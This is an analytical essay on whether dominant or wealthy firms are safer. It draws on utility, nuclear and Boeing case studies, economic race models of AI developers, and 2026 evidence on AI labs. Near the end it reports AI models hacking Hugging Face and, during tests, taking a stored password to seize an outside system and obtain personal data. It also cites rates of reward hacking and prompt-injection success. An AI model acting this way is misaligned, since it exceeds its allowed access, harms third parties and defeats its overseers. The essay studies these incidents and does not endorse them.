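Accident investigations can provide the detail that these statistics lack, but they cover only companies that had accidents. Suppose that one in ten dominant companies and one in ten small ones have a serious safety failure each decade. A researcher who studies only the dominant companies that failed may find cost-cutting and ignored warnings at all of them. He would have found much the same at the small companies that failed, so he cannot learn from these cases whether dominance is dangerous. Most large companies have also cut some costs, and investigators look for those cuts after a disaster.

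Such cases can still disprove a claim that allows no exceptions, such as that a company with plenty of money and a secure market will always take care. Investigators can read internal documents and question employees, so the cases can also show how a particular decision came about, but not how often such decisions occur.

#### Pacific Gas and Electric

On 9 September 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), whose household customers could not switch to another gas network. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the rupture to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's records described the pipe as seamless, and its inspection method could not detect a faulty weld. After the explosion, PG&E took 95 minutes to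 stop the flow of gas.

Auditors working for the state's utility regulator then found that PG&E's gas transmission and storage business took in about $430 million more between 1999 and 2010 than it needed to earn its authorised profit. Between 1997 and 2010 it spent about $39 million less on operations and maintenance, and about $93 million less on capital projects, than the regulator had allowed for when setting prices. The extra revenue was more than three times the two shortfalls combined.

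The audit is hard to reconcile with the view that firms neglect safety because they lack money. PG&E as a whole did run out of money after California's electricity crisis and was in bankruptcy from 2001 to 2004, so it may have needed some of the gas revenue elsewhere. But the auditors' figures also cover the six years after the bankruptcy ended.

The case also fits the quiet-life argument less well than it first appears. A manager who uses a monopoly to avoid trouble would probably let costs rise, for instance by hiring more people than the company needs. PG&E spent less than it was allowed to and earned more, which looks more like an attempt to increase profit. Its monopoly mattered because customers could not leave, but the state's price regulation may have mattered as much. Regulators set a utility's prices for several years at a time, based on what they expect it to spend. Until the next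 review, the company can usually keep whatever it saves, including money intended for maintenance.

In 2015 the state regulator imposed a penalty of $1.6 billion on PG&E for the explosion, about twelve times the two shortfalls in spending. If managers had known the true risk, they would probably have decided that the savings were not worth it, but they could not have known it because their records were wrong. The NTSB also blamed the regulators, who had exempted old pipelines from pressure tests and failed to notice how poor PG&E's inspection programme was.

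Gas utilities almost everywhere have local monopolies, so monopoly alone cannot explain why this explosion happened at PG&E. A better test would compare gas monopolies that earned more than their regulators intended with those that did not.

#### Northeast Utilities

Northeast Utilities ran the three Millstone nuclear reactors in Connecticut. In the early 1990s it still had a protected market for its electricity, but its managers expected to lose that protection. The economists Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal argue in a 2005 book that the company tried to become a low-cost producer before competition arrived, and so held down spending on its reactors while maintenance problems built up.

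By the spring of 1996 all three reactors had shut down. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, had complained for years that one of them was moving all its fuel into the storage pool at once during refuelling, which broke the terms of its licence. The NRC found that the plants departed from their licences in many other ways, and that managers had created a workplace hostile to employees who raised safety concerns. The commissioners required their own approval before any of the reactors could restart. One returned to service in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never ran again.

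Nobody died at Millstone, and the reactors released no large amount of radiation. The company had broken safety rules, which is weaker evidence of danger than an accident. But the NRC stepped in before it became clear how dangerous the plants were.

The case supports both sides of the argument about competition. Managers cut costs because they expected to face rivals, so one could blame competition. But the company was still protected and had not yet lost a customer to a rival. The refuelling practice that Galatis objected to dated from the 1970s, long before anyone expected competition, and the company had broken its licence for years without correcting the problem.

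The period just before a market opens to competition may be especially dangerous. Customers still cannot leave, but the company expects to lose the rents that, in Klein and Leffler's model, give it a reason to protect its reputation. This argument only partly fits Northeast Utilities, because the company needed working reactors to compete. The shutdown left it with idle plants and a large bill for replacement power. Its managers seem to have misjudged what the cuts would cost them.

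Northeast Utilities sold the Millstone plant in 2001, during the wave of sales that Hausman studied. Comparisons of the plant before and after the sale need care because the years before the sale were unusually bad. Some improvement was likely under any owner, and the NRC had already forced much of it before the sale.

#### Boeing

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had not described the software in its pilot manuals.

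Only one other company, Airbus, sold aircraft comparable to Boeing's, but it put Boeing under great pressure. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. In 2011 American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, prepared to place a large order with Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, a faster and cheaper option. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the new Airbus had led Boeing to put costs and the schedule ahead of safety.

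The committee also described how Boeing tried to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. This gave Boeing a strong reason to play down any difference between the two versions. The case shows how buyers can see some features of a product better than others. Airlines knew what they would pay for fuel, training and the aircraft itself, and Boeing competed hard on all three, but airlines could not see that the software relied on one sensor.

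Boeing made a profit in every year of the aircraft's development, and between 2013 and early 2019 it spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares. A second sensor would have cost a tiny fraction of that, so a shortage of money does not explain the decision to rely on one. Critics of the buybacks argue that Boeing was too concerned with pleasing shareholders, which fits the evidence from other industries on earnings pressure. But the buybacks do not show that safety projects went without funding, because a company with enough money for both can still make a bad decision when it is in a hurry.

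Boeing's next major failure came after five straight years of losses. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX operated by Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. It blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly. Boeing had serious failures both when it was very profitable and when it was losing billions, while its place in the duopoly stayed much the same.

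A duopoly may combine the disadvantages of competition and of protection from it. When a manufacturer launches a new aircraft, airlines can threaten to take orders worth billions of dollars to its rival, which gives the manufacturer reason to hurry. Once airlines have ordered, they cannot easily switch, because the rival may have no free production slots for years and their pilots have trained on the first manufacturer's aircraft. Boeing's largest penalty for the 737 MAX crashes stemmed from regulators' decisions to ground the aircraft, which lasted 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries.

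Airbus competed with Boeing in the same duopoly, but its new A320 had no comparable failure, which is evidence against blaming the duopoly alone. Airbus may have been more careful, but it also had an easier engineering problem. The A320 stands higher off the ground than the 737, so larger engines fitted under its wings with less effect on the aircraft's handling.

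## Models of AI developers choosing between speed and safety

Economists have mostly studied AI developers with mathematical models because there are no long accident records to compare. These models show what a company would do under certain assumptions, not how companies actually behave, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether a dominant developer is safer.

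### The first race model

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

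If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − µ/(e·n)

or zero if µ is at least e·n. More teams mean more danger, because a team that is unlikely to win loses little by cutting its own safety. The formulas in the paper give the following risks when e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
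| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

The bottom row of the table matters most for a market leader. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 leaves none. A leader with a large enough lead is therefore safe in this model, but only because it can't use its lead for anything else, such as earning more by finishing a year earlier.

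### More firms and richer firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as money, between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to be first, while safety makes disaster less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives.

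A small invented example shows why. Each of n firms puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to s, and if it wins, it causes a disaster with probability s. A safe win is worth V to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm D. If firm i chooses sᵢ while every other firm chooses s, firm i expects to gain

[sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)V − (sᵢ² + (n − 1)s²)D] / [sᵢ + (n − 1)s]

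Each firm chooses the share that makes its own expected gain as large as possible. In equilibrium, where no firm could do better by changing its share alone, they all choose

s = (n − 1)V / [(2n − 1)V + nD]

Since every firm chooses the same s, this is also the chance of disaster.

| | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if D = 0 | 0% | 33% | 40% | 44% |
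| Chance of disaster if D = V | 0% | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Each firm's expected gain if D = V | V | 0.20V | 0 | −0.14V |

With five firms, each one expects a net loss from the race but takes part anyway, because dropping out would double that loss. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance of the prize, and the other four would still cause a disaster 29 percent of the time.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar turning point. Firms race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could be one reason some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

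Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be disastrous when the number of firms is below the same critical number, but more likely to be disastrous when it is above.

The invented example behaves in the same way once waiting has a cost. Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent a year, D = V, and a firm that put everything into speed would need ten years on average to finish. With five times the resources, it would need two. If r is the interest rate multiplied by that number of years, the equilibrium share solves

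(3n − 1)s² − (n − 1 − 4r)s − r = 0

which gives these chances of disaster.

| Resources of each firm | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years to finish at full speed | 21% | 23% | 25% | 27% |
| Two years to finish at full speed | 14% | 21% | 25% | 28% |
| No cost of waiting | 0% | 20% | 25% | 29% |

A firm that expects to gain from the race wants the prize soon. If it has more resources, it can spend heavily on safety and still finish fairly quickly, so it can take more care. A firm that expects a loss would rather delay the outcome, which gives it a reason to go slowly. More resources weaken that reason, because the outcome will arrive soon anyway. With three firms, each expects to break even, so its resources don't affect how much care it takes.

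The lone firm looked perfectly careful in the first table because it had no lax managers and no cost of delay. Without that cost, it could put almost nothing into speed and wait as long as it liked. Once waiting costs money, the lone firm accepts a 14 or 21 percent chance of disaster. It is still the safest case in each row, but a poor lone firm is no safer than two rich rivals.

These results suggest different policies for different markets. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring fewer competitors combined with more support for those that remain. Restricting computing power, a common proposal, could backfire in a market with few firms. The paper says only that consolidation and the other policies it considers can improve welfare in some circumstances.

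One of those policies is for a firm to commit publicly to going slower. In the example with two firms, D = 0 and no cost of waiting, suppose one firm commits to a share of 25 percent instead of 33. Its rival then does best by slowing to 31 percent, and the chance of disaster falls from 33 to 28 percent. Both firms gain, but the firm that commits gains less than 1 percent while its rival gains about 15 percent, so each would prefer the other to commit first.

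Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about such commitments. His model has three labs whose race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure he takes from a published scenario and doesn't present as an estimate. If one lab nearly stops its research on more capable models, the others slow down only somewhat, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A rule that held all three to the same pace would cut it to 6 percent. Rivals may even speed up when one lab slows down slightly, if the prize for winning is small compared with what a lab is worth without it.

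### Why two rivals may be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year before the joint paper, presents a model in which extra competitors make the race safer. Each firm decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. The least restricted technology determines whether that happens.

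All firms end up equally reckless. A firm more careful than its most reckless rival would lower its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. How reckless they are depends only on the firm that values winning most. In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe with N firms is

1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)·α·π)]

where π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a small technical advantage improves a firm's chance of winning. With π = 0.1, so that firms fear the catastrophe ten times as much as they want the prize, the formula gives the following risks.

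| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small advantages matter little (α = 3) | 7% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Small advantages matter a lot (α = 30) | 42% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

These are the safest outcomes possible in the model. Maximum recklessness by all firms is also always an equilibrium, because no firm can make the world safer by being more careful on its own.

In this model, as in the earlier example, a lone developer would take less risk than two rivals. The models differ on what happens when a third firm enters because they differ on who can cause the disaster. In the earlier example, a firm's own recklessness matters only if it wins. Going from one equal rival to four cuts its chance of winning from a half to a fifth. The amount it adds to that chance by going 1 percent faster falls by a much smaller proportion, from 0.25 to 0.16 percentage points. Each firm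 therefore becomes more reckless as rivals enter.

In Polborn's model, a firm's gain from recklessness shrinks in the same way as the number of rivals grows, but its expected loss hardly falls. The firm can cause a catastrophe whether or not it wins, and it bears the full loss however many others are also harmed.

Polborn also assumes that every firm's technology becomes dangerous at the same unknown point, so if nine firms have already reached a certain level of risk, a tenth at that level adds no further risk. This assumption seems reasonable for his historical example, the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because that would have depended on physics common to every bomb. It is less convincing for AI systems that could each fail for a different reason, because each new developer would then add a separate chance of disaster.

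In one version of Gan's model, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, and labs may slow down as more of them join. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case he calculates, from one lab to five. A merger that reduced five developers to four would therefore help in Gan's model and do harm in Polborn's, even though developers might respond to it in the same way in both.

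### Leaders that can afford to wait

Most of these models treat competitors as equals, or let them choose their speed only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits.

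Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader may advance a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pause until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern is possible. The leader pauses to protect its future profits, which is much the same reason that Klein and Leffler's firm keeps its promises. But pausing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a rival could build a large lead before anyone noticed.

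A rich firm may also slow down because it has more to lose. Suppose that in the two-firm example, with no penalty for waiting, an established company has a business worth V that a disaster would destroy, while a newcomer can lose only its chance of the prize.

| Competitors | Share put into speed | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two newcomers | 33% each | 33% |
| Established company and newcomer | about 24% and 30% | 27% |
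| Two established companies | 20% each | 20% |

When the established company races a poorer rival, it is the more careful of the two, but it takes more risk than it would against an equally rich rival. It also wins only 44 percent of the time. So a rich developer can be safer than its rival without making the race as a whole very safe.

Without any rival, a company may still release its technology too early if most of the harm would fall on others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a monopolist's incentives match society's only when

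(H − L)/L = C/Π

where H is the total harm from an unsafe system, L is the part the company pays for, C is the benefit to customers beyond what they pay, and Π is the company's profit. If customers gain 50 cents for every dollar of profit, the company should bear two-thirds of the harm. If it bears less, it is too eager to release the system. If it bears more, it is too cautious, because it counts most of the harm and none of its customers' gains.

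In this model, adding a second company can lead to earlier or later releases. If being first brings a large advantage, both companies may release their systems too early. But if each can learn whether its own system is safe by watching what happens to its rival's, both may wait for the other to go first, even when both would be better off releasing early. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which is plausible for a faulty chatbot but not for a system that causes an irreversible disaster.

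### Everyday failures

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary failures rather than catastrophes. One example is a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In its setup, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. Those firms bear the cost of the failures, and both they and the supplier can pay for more safety training.

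The supplier's training benefits every firm that uses the model, but the supplier gains only through the fees it charges. It negotiates these with each firm separately and keeps only part of what a safer model is worth to them. As long as the firms also do some training of their own, the supplier's investment, as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit, is

b^(1/(1 − ρ))

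where b is the share of the benefit that the supplier captures and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the firms' own uses. If both are one half, the supplier invests only a quarter of that amount.

A supplier with more bargaining power captures a larger share of the return on safety, so it invests more. Market power therefore improves safety here even though the supplier does not fear losing its position. But Tsoy's main model has only one supplier, so it cannot show whether a dominant supplier would be safer than several competing ones.

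A firm that uses the model can lower its costs and take business from rivals by having fewer failures, so these firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit. But competition also lowers profits, which reduces the return on safety. Stronger competition can therefore raise or lower total investment in safety, depending on the number of firms and how similar their products are.

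This theory applies best to harms that customers notice and firms pay for. A travel agency has much more reason to demand a chatbot that does not mislead its customers than to pay for research on whether a future model might help somebody build a weapon.

### Managers, regulators and unpaid damage

All these models assume that firms do whatever best serves their own interests, so the models can't capture the quiet-life argument that a firm without competitors may become lax. When a model finds that a lone developer is the safest, the result reflects the benefit of removing the race but leaves out one of the main reasons to worry about monopoly.

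Most of the models also leave out a regulator who sets a minimum level of safety. Suppose an inspector in the invented example could stop every firm from putting more than 10 percent of its resources into speed. If waiting carried no penalty, firms would go up to the limit whether there were two or five of them, and the chance of disaster would be 10 percent in either case. The number of firms would then matter only if it affected how well they obeyed the rule. Tsoy does consider minimum standards, assuming perfect enforcement, and finds that they never reduce total safety investment, although very strict ones could drive the supplier out of the market.

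Most of the models also leave out limited liability. In the example, D is only the loss a firm itself would bear. Suppose a disaster does harm worth ten times the prize. If each of two firms had to bear a loss that large, each would put about 4 percent of its resources into speed. If each could lose only a tenth of the prize before going bankrupt, each would put in 31 percent, almost as much as a firm with nothing to lose.

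Even a very large loss from a catastrophe may not deter a firm from racing if the loss would be the same whether the firm led or followed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect", in which the loss drops out of the decision to race. The paper concludes that well-designed private liability could still deter unsafe releases, because it would fall on the firm responsible. Such liability would deter a rich developer more than a poor one, and only if courts could still collect after the disaster.

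## How rich and leading AI developers have behaved

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came closest to being a secure market leader in AI in 2023. Its model GPT-4 spent about a year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. No model since has stayed on top for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

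### Whether any developer is a secure leader

The count of 17 understates how secure companies were, because a company often overtakes its own model. The scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026 imply these leads over the best model from any other company.

| Date | Top model | Company | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2.9 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 3.0 |
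| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 1.3 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 0.3 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 2.4 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 0.3 |

OpenAI led on these scores for all but 23 days of the ten months. The last row is disputable. The news site ProPakistani reported in June that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but it was slightly behind in Epoch's later figures.

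The leads were also short. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or about four months. At that rate, two points a month, OpenAI's lead in April equalled about two and a half months of progress, and Anthropic closed it in less than seven weeks. In *AI #195*, from late 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the two companies level again, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equal to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index.

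A company can top a capability index without having much market power. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites figures from the research firm Morningstar in which the price of processing text with AI fell by 97 percent between the end of 2024 and late 2026. OpenAI cut its prices by 80 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the prices of its Claude Opus models by 20 percent in September. But customers don't always buy the cheapest model. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money in August, even though open models handled more than half of the text.

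Anthropic can therefore charge more than its cheapest rivals, which is a form of market power, but it has to keep releasing good models to hold that position. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Klein and Leffler argue that future profits keep a firm honest only if it expects them to last. An AI developer expects to lose most of its current sales within a year unless its next model is also good, so it may worry more about releasing that model late than about its reputation for safety.

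The 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, claims that firms in highly competitive markets underinvest in safety. This claim is hard to test in AI because all the leading developers face strong competition. There is no leading developer without it to use as a comparison.

OpenAI's year in front, the longest lead in the industry, is the closest available case, and its safety record in that period was mixed. The company says it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. That July, it promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI broke up the team the same month. This evidence covers only one company in one year, and OpenAI could see rivals catching up.

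### Whether richer developers are safer

Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended mainly on investors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, based on accounts that were reported in the press but not officially filed. That is an operating margin of about −160 percent, far below any in the airline studies.

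Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Its operating margin rose from about −184 percent to −4 percent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable because more cash came in than went out, but by the measure used for airlines it made a loss in that half-year.

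A company with that much cash can still be exposed to a downturn. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has promised to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace, and that it owes this money however its business does. These commitments are rather like debt. They don't prevent Anthropic from paying for safety now, but if its growth stopped, it could end up like the indebted firms discussed earlier.

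For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The table compares the two companies that depend on investors with the three that belong to large businesses with other income.

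| Developer | Main source of money | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and AI customers | C+ | B− | D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Investors and AI customers | C+ | C+ | D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's advertising | C+ | C | D | 2.01 |
| Meta | Its own advertising | D+ | C− | F | 1.32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba's online shopping | F | D− | F | 0.87 |

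"Existential safety" here means preparation for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

The three companies with rich parents average 1.40, and the two that depend on investors average 2.47. If profit improved safety, one would expect the opposite. But five companies are too few to establish much. Even if money made no difference, the two that depend on investors would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. Anthropic's founders also set the company up with safety as a stated aim, so the difference may be due more to founders than to money.

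Having less money doesn't seem to improve safety performance either. The other four companies in the index, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all score below 0.9. Mistral, which came last, has far less money than the leaders, and this may partly explain its score. Lack of money is a poor explanation for xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and fell from fourth place to seventh in the six months before the summer edition.

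#### What the grades measure

The grades mostly describe what companies do and disclose, so they are closer to an inspection of an airline's procedures than to its accident record. Reviewers relied on public documents and a questionnaire, which only five of the nine companies answered. A secretive company may therefore get a lower grade than it deserves. Anthropic's best grade, a B+, is in information sharing, one of the six domains. Leaving that domain out does not change the order of the five companies in the table, but secrecy can also lower grades in the other domains.

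Reviewers have criticized safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, for problems that often seem to have little to do with money. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override their own safety advisers. It also finds that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' approval. Fixing either problem would cost almost nothing, but it would limit executives' freedom.

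Tests of the models themselves give a less clear ranking. In late 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker of how models behave when they act on their own. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked 0.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's best models 4.1 percent, compared with 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for a model from Nvidia, one of the most profitable companies in the world.

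Google did very well on one test and badly on the other, perhaps partly because Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of its faster, cheaper models, whereas Argon is a flagship. The Nvidia model is open-weight, and open models generally did worse than closed ones. In these tests, the kind of model a company sells seems to matter more than how much money it has.

#### The missing figures on spending

Safety spending would be the most direct evidence of how money affects safety, but developers publish no figures that allow a comparison. The Future of Life Institute could not grade companies on how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, because the companies rarely disclose it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that figure alone does not show how much of the computing was used to test models for danger.

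A disclosure rule would also have to define safety spending. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions plainly counts. Training it to follow instructions accurately may count too, although customers would pay for that anyway, and a company that wanted to look careful could include both.

Nobody can test the link between profit and accidents among AI developers, as Rose did for airlines, because spending figures and a long accident record are not available. The ratings so far resemble her result for the largest carriers, where she found no clear link. That would make sense if every leading developer can already afford the precautions it wants, because more money would then not lead it to take more.

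### Promises that depend on being ahead

Anthropic has come closer than any other developer to writing the argument about secure leaders into its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that increasingly powerful models need. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it adopted a new version of the policy, under which it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

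A reasonable argument for this condition is that if the most careful developer stops while the others continue, a less careful one may build the most powerful system, and the pause will have made the world less safe. A company with a long lead can stop for a few months without that risk.

But under this condition, the promise does not apply when rivals are close together, which is when most race models predict the greatest danger. Close competition has been normal on Epoch's index. Anthropic was not in front at any date in the table of leads, and the one-point lead it briefly seemed to have in June was worth about two weeks of progress. If a significant lead meant three months, or six points, no company in the table would have had one at any time. If all developers had adopted the same condition, none would have had to pause.

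Anthropic does not have to judge its position by this index, and it may know of unreleased models that affect the comparison. This discretion is also a weakness, because Anthropic decides whether its own lead is significant, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to decide that it isn't.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, citing the safety index, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Google and Meta could afford a delay more easily than almost any other company, so their retreat is some evidence that developers avoid pausing because they fear falling behind, and that money does not remove this fear.

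Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Suppose, for example, that a new model would raise this by 10 percent. Releasing it a month late would cost $560 million in revenue, about 0.4 percent of the company's cash. But if a tenth of its customers moved permanently to a rival during that month, it would lose $560 million every month. Anthropic can easily afford the first loss, but having more cash doesn't reduce its incentive to avoid the second.

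Anthropic makes the same point to investors, though without the arithmetic. In its prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public, it warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors," as Yeni Şafak quotes it. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic refuses to slow down alone, plans to have AI help build better AI, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

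#### Agreeing to slow down together

Several developers say they would slow down if others did. Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each offer depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can check. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

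These offers are easy to make because their conditions are so hard to meet, but they fit the race models in which every firm would gain from a slowdown but would prefer that another firm start it. They also suggest that the companies think competition makes them less careful than they would like to be. There is some reason to doubt this, since a company accused of recklessness has a strong incentive to blame its rivals.

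Developers have been more willing to act alone when doing so doesn't slow them down much. Without waiting for anyone else, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who examine a company's work from the inside. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since allowed embedded evaluators in some form. He also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described further steps the company is taking by itself and five things he wants from legislation.

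OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so it falls as models improve. An agreement to slow down needs a measure like this so that no company can hide its progress from the others. A single number would be easy to compare but might miss much of what makes a system dangerous, such as improvements from later training or better tools.

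### What led companies to pause in 2026

Despite these incentives, several developers delayed work in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October because of safety concerns, although its revenue was growing fast. Meta also delayed a model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay in September while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

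One could read this as evidence that success allows companies to be more cautious. The three companies were among the richest in the industry, and at least two of them had rapidly growing sales. A struggling developer might have released the model anyway.

The evidence that a lead causes developers to wait is weaker. OpenAI paused in the summer, after Anthropic had caught up with it. Meta was behind both, and its model Muse Spark scored 154.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, the same month OpenAI reached 161.3. If waiting required a comfortable lead, Meta should have been the last to wait.

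Incidents explain the timing better, at least at OpenAI, which paused after its models had attacked another company. Four Anthropic models also got into real computer systems during safety tests, because a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model that could not complete its task found a stored password, took control of an outside system, changed the system's settings and obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

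The two companies with the highest safety grades were therefore also the two whose models broke into other people's systems. The grades may still have been right, because the companies with the most capable models, which also run the most tests, have the most opportunities for such incidents. As with airlines, the companies that report most diligently can also look the worst. But the reviewers had finished collecting evidence before the attack by OpenAI's models, and the procedures that earned OpenAI good grades did not prevent it.

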